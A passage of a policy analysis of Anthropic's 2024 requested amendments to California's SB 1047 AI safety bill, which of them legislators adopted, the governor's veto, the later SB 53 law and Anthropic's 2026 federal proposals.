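Anthropic proposed neither. Shavell also listed direct safety regulation and criminal penalties as remedies, but Anthropic asked legislators to cut back the regulation and delete mentions of criminal penalties. Shavell saw drawbacks in every remedy, including regulation, which depends on the regulator's ability to devise good rules, and he suggested that a combination would work best. On this analysis, liability seems useful as part of AI safety law but unable to adequately replace the other parts.

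### Noticing the danger in time

Damages cannot bring back the dead, but the argument for liability is that companies change their behaviour in advance when they expect to pay. Anthropic's proposal would also have let the state act against an imminent catastrophic risk, though somebody would have had to notice the risk first. No specialist agency would have received SSPs, and the public would have seen redacted versions, so warnings would have had to come largely from employees.

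The July bill protected employees who told the Attorney General that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their company was breaking no law. Anthropic wanted to limit this protection to reports of false statements about an SSP or failures to follow it. That rule would not have protected an engineer at Larch who reported that the 50 questions were worthless, because Larch was following its SSP.

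Dempsey worried that broad protection could lead to spurious complaints that leak intellectual property or disrupt a company for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. He added that California's existing whistleblower law would still apply, though it is unclear how much that would help someone whose employer was following a weak but lawful plan. In a company with hundreds of employees, somebody will probably raise a false alarm eventually, but a confidential report to the Attorney General does limited damage if it is wrong. This is probably the hardest of Anthropic's requests to defend.

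### What the laptop comparison supports

The difference between a laptop and an AI model is a good reason to hold developers responsible for some misuse, but not to wait until the misuse happens. If a developer can train a model before release to refuse dangerous requests, the state can also ask before release whether the training worked.

Developers have much less control over a model once they publish its weights. Ball noted that people with the weights can remove a model's safeguards, often with very little computing power. The developer's position is then closer to the laptop maker's, although the developer chose to publish the weights.

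Ball also wanted to use liability in nearly the opposite way. Developers could opt in to certification by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees, and in return the law would shield them from tort liability for their customers' misuse. This would trade part of Anthropic's deterrent for outside checks before any harm occurs.

### The dispute over Anthropic's motives

Some critics thought Anthropic was trying to stop the bill. In late 2025, Mikhail Samin, who runs two small AI governance nonprofits, alleged that Anthropic had lobbied hard to weaken the bill, had tried to kill it, and had behaved better than other AI companies only because its own staff pressured it.

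The physicist Max Tegmark complained in 2024 that Anthropic's amendments involved the jurisdiction of every committee in the legislature, which gave each one another chance to kill the bill. Anthropic replied that it wanted to refocus the bill on frontier safety. Lovely reported that Anthropic belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill, and had taken $6 billion in investment from Google and Amazon. Anthropic asked legislators to drop the rule on identifying large cloud customers, which would have affected Amazon's cloud business far more than Anthropic. It said the rule duplicated federal requirements.

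A member of Anthropic's alignment team replied to Samin online, calling the first charge complicated and the other two false. The employee said Anthropic had tried to move from a strong but unviable bill to a weaker, viable one.

Samin accused Anthropic of opposing all pre-harm enforcement and any requirement to develop SSPs, but its letter proposed keeping some pre-harm enforcement and making SSPs compulsory. He was right that the letter asked for a weaker bill. His claim that Anthropic tried to kill the bill rests partly on unnamed sources, and the public evidence fits either account.

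The employee's defence also has a gap. The bill was passing its votes easily, so the main danger was a veto. Concessions did not prevent one, and unconditional support from a leading developer might have helped more. One researcher at a top AI company told Lovely that safety colleagues there seemed broadly supportive of the bill and "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". Dempsey did argue that a narrower bill would attract wider support. But he presented deterrence as the better policy on its merits, not merely as the most the legislature could get.

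## Which amendments were adopted, and what became of the approach?

Senator Wiener amended SB 1047 on 15 August 2024, as it left the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The table compares the requests in Dempsey's July letter with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text both houses passed at the end of August. By this count, legislators adopted 4 of Anthropic's 17 requests in full, adopted 9 in part, and rejected 4. Splitting the requests differently would change the totals slightly.

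| Anthropic's request | Outcome | What the final bill did |
|---|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or ignored SSPs, false statements and imminent catastrophic risk | Partly adopted | Allowed fines only after harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions for any violation |
| Let developers decide what their SSPs contain | Partly adopted | Softened the standard to reasonable care, but kept a list of required contents |
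| Make the quality of the SSP a factor in judging reasonable care | Adopted | Listed it among four factors |
| Abolish the FMD | Partly adopted | Moved its main powers to another agency and kept its board |
| Drop the uniform pricing rule | Adopted | Removed it |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Not adopted | Kept them |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements or breaches of the SSP | Not adopted | Still protected reports of unreasonable risk |
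| Drop whistleblower duties for contractors | Partly adopted | Let contractors use the developer's reporting channel, but still barred them from silencing or punishing staff |
| Have developers publish redacted SSPs instead of filing them with the state | Partly adopted | Required publication, plus a copy for the Attorney General |
| Remove perjury and other criminal penalties | Adopted | Removed the perjury clause |
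| Demand less exact and reproducible test plans | Partly adopted | Moved the detailed record of tests from before training to before release |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model early | Adopted | Exempted "reasonable evaluation" from the rules on use |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Partly adopted | Stopped naming deletion as a remedy, but did not add secure storage |
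| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly adopted | Added the $10 million figure only |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from critical harms | Partly adopted | Exempted products where the duties conflict with a federal contract |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Not adopted | Kept it |
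| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Not adopted | Kept the 72-hour deadline |

### Fines and injunctions

The 3 July version of the California Legislature's *CA SB1047* let the Attorney General seek a fine for any violation, but a court could issue an injunction only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. After the August amendments, the Attorney General could seek an injunction for any violation, but a developer could be fined only if its violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

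Legislators cut back fines further than Anthropic had asked. Dempsey had not asked them to end fines for missing or ignored SSPs, or for false statements about them. Under the final text, a developer that never wrote an SSP would have faced no fine until something went wrong. The bill barred misleading statements about an SSP only where they already broke another state law, so a false statement that caused no harm could have been penalized only under that other law.

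Some news coverage overstated the change. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. But the state could still have sued for an injunction, and harm short of a catastrophe could have triggered a fine.

The usefulness of the injunctions is harder to judge. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, pointed out that California courts grant them only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. The Attorney General could have asked a judge to order better tests from Larch, the hypothetical developer with 50 multiple-choice questions. But the judge would have had to accept that a weak test plan threatened irreparable injury, and Larch would have paid no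 fine in the meantime.

### What remained of the Frontier Model Division

The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill but gave three of its jobs to the Government Operations Agency: updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and setting rules for auditors. Anthropic had wanted the agency to have only the first job, and only to raise the thresholds so that the bill would cover fewer models. The final text let the agency raise or lower them.

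The Board of Frontier Models, which would have supervised the FMD, grew from five members to nine. The new members would have included experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The board would have had to approve the FMD's regulations and guidance before they took effect. Its members could not have a financial interest in any company it regulated.

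Audits became stricter in some ways. The June text had required an auditor's certificate before release, but the 3 July text had already replaced this with a yearly audit from 2028, so Larch would have needed an audit but not a certificate. The final text brought the first audits forward to 2026, made the state's rules for auditors binding, and introduced fines for auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings. It also required developers to publish redacted audit reports. Dempsey's list of changes had not mentioned audits.

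The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division's task of drafting jury instructions, but they let courts compare a developer's safety and security protocol with its rivals' when judging reasonable care. This was close to what Anthropic had proposed. The comparison was "relevant but not conclusive", so a good protocol would not have guaranteed a successful defence.

### Fine-tuning, testing and deletion

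The final bill's fine-tuning threshold looks like a concession to Anthropic, though it left out the company's 10 percent rule. For any covered model trained from scratch, which cost more than $100 million, that rule would have set the threshold above $10 million. For a $1 billion model, it would have been $100 million. The final bill instead required fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which would probably have made more companies responsible for models they had adapted. It still gave small developers a fixed dollar figure that no agency could change.

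Anthropic made its request about testing because training can last for months, and a developer cannot know at the start exactly which tests it will run at the end. The amendments required only a testing procedure before training. Before release, the developer had to record its specific tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them. This seems a sensible compromise, since developers still had to provide evidence of testing but no longer had to commit to specific tests too early.

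Deletion is the least clear of the partial cases. The July text explicitly let a court order it, and Anthropic objected that this could destroy an asset that had taken enormous time and money to build. The final text did not mention deletion but let a court grant "any other relief" it considered appropriate, so a judge might still have ordered it in an extreme case.

### Did the changes weaken the bill?

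Wiener acknowledged Anthropic's part, saying that legislators had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and that he believed they had addressed the company's core concerns. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill while making it more likely to pass the Assembly. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog wrote that the bill's framework was intact but that the changes Anthropic recommended had loosened legal liability.

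The amendments weakened the bill's provisions on fines, which were the state's most direct way to punish carelessness before anyone got hurt. But the public would have seen more of each company's plans, and audits would have started two years earlier. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk survived, although the state could have enforced it before any harm occurred only by seeking a court order.

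The amendments did not win over opponents. Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, called them "more about optics than substance". He thought they appeased a couple of leading AI companies and did little for universities and open-source developers. On the day of the amendments, eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Newsom urging him to veto the bill.

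### Amodei's letter of 21 August

On 21 August 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom about the amended bill. He described it as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill", which fits the table fairly well. He did not ask Newsom to sign it, but he wrote that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", adding that Anthropic was not certain of this.

Amodei saw three main benefits. First, companies would have to adopt SSPs and be honest about them. Some had no such plan, and nothing stopped others from misleading the public about theirs. Second, tying liability to the quality of an SSP would encourage companies to make their plans effective. Third, companies would have to put more effort into the science of reducing risk. He thought serious misuse could become possible in perhaps one to three years, and he doubted that Congress would act in time.

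Amodei's largest remaining concern was how the audits would interact with state guidance. The guidance was not binding, and developers did not have to follow an auditor's recommendations. But auditors had to measure compliance with the whole bill, including the vague duty of reasonable care, under binding rules from the Government Operations Agency. As he understood it, this would not bring back unnecessary enforcement before any harm occurred, but he thought the wording was ambiguous enough to worry about. He also thought the injunction power could lead to overreach, and he repeated Anthropic's complaints about the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the whistleblower provisions. He thought all of these burdens were manageable if the state acted with restraint.

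The letter also took a broader view of regulation than Dempsey's. Amodei wrote that under transparency alone, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval, so the law needed "harder incentives" too. He mentioned liability, private regulators and the regulation of insurance as options. He thought prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established.

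### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August, and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Senator Scott Wiener's office reported the votes as 49 to 15 in the Assembly (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and 29 to 9 in the Senate (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). The copy of Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki gives later figures of 48 to 16 and 30 to 9. The most likely explanation is that a few members changed or added their votes afterwards.

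Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Foley & Lardner highlighted his concern about which models it covered. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a system in a high-risk setting.

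None of Anthropic's requests would have addressed this objection. Dempsey accepted a threshold based on cost and computing power, and wanted the state to be able to narrow the law's coverage further. Newsom's stated reason for the veto concerned a part of the bill that the August concessions hardly touched, so the veto is poor evidence on whether those concessions were too small or too large.

### SB 53 and the missing liability clause

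Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED. Newsom signed it later that month, as KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported.

SB 53 is much closer to Anthropic's July 2024 framework than the final SB 1047 was. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework (the new name for an SSP). They have 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, the deadline Dempsey had asked for. The state can fine a developer for failing to publish or follow its framework, or for making false statements, even if no harm has occurred. The law also requires no audits and no customer checks by cloud providers.

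Late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The full duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine is at most 0.2 percent of such a developer's annual revenue. The amendments also excused false statements that a company made in good faith and with reasonable grounds, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that caused harm.

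Anthropic accepted more than it had wanted mainly on whistleblower protection. SB 53 protects employees who report violations and those who report specific and substantial dangers to public health or safety from catastrophic risk. An employee whose company was following a weak plan could therefore have some protection, which Dempsey's version would not have offered.

SB 53 does not contain the liability rule that Dempsey had called "the core of the proposal". The California Legislature's digest describes a civil penalty, enforced by the Attorney General, for breaking the Act. The Act does not tie a developer's responsibility for a catastrophe to the quality of its framework. Ordinary negligence law still applies, and a victim's lawyer could use a published framework as evidence, but SB 53 does not specify how much weight courts should give it.

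Larch could therefore publish its plan to ask 50 multiple-choice questions, ask them, and comply with this part of the law. Amodei had warned about a situation much like this in August 2024, except that SB 53 fines companies that break their own promises. Anthropic still called SB 53 a strong foundation. It suggested three improvements: a better way than computing power to decide which models to cover, more detail about tests and safeguards, and a power for regulators to update the rules. It did not suggest adding liability. Asking for regulators to have this power was also a change from July 2024, when Anthropic had warned about giving a state agency wide discretion.

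When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it contrasted the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year. Amodei had described the amended SB 1047 less harshly, saying that SSPs were flexible policies whose details were up to the companies.

New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. It requires large developers to publish safety plans, but gives them 72 hours to report incidents, the deadline that Anthropic had wanted California to extend. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state laws and bills up to June 2026 and found that states still disagreed on key definitions and on whom to cover.

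### Anthropic's position in 2026

By June 2026 Anthropic wanted much more than transparency. In its Advanced AI Framework, it asked Congress to require independent safety testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay releases that posed catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). The tests would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and the use of AI to speed up AI development.

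The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. They would cover only developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development, which would exempt most startups. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes Amodei's accompanying essay as a call for President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make testing mandatory. Amodei also thought even stricter rules might become necessary.

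A power to block a release is enforcement before harm, which Anthropic had asked California to limit sharply two years earlier. This is not a complete reversal, since the company had already said in March 2024 that it expected the law to require third-party testing eventually. Such a power also lets developers choose how to make their models safe enough to pass, unlike a list of compulsory safeguards. But the government would judge whether those choices were good enough, and in July 2024 Anthropic wanted that judgement to wait until after a catastrophe, unless the danger was imminent.

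In August 2024, Amodei was roughly right about when prescriptive rules would make sense, but his reason for them seems to have changed. He had expected them to make sense once best practices were better established. In its 2026 framework, Anthropic still described the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI as young, and said it was more confident in some of its proposals than others. By then, the stronger argument for such rules was the speed of AI progress. Amodei pointed out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models that could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier now wrote most of the software at the leading AI companies. If the danger grows faster than knowledge of how to control it, a government may have to act while the science is still immature, an argument that critics of the 2024 letter could also have made.

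Anthropic wrote the framework mainly for the federal government and encouraged states to adapt it to their own powers and expertise. It also asked Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US to require safety tests for most capable AI models* (2026).

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November 2026 in an essay on five principles for AI legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported his warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, noted that Anthropic had voluntarily adopted some of the measures he wanted the government to require of every frontier developer, and that his proposals had been coolly received outside the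 company. Democrats, whose leaders have called for AI legislation, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill.
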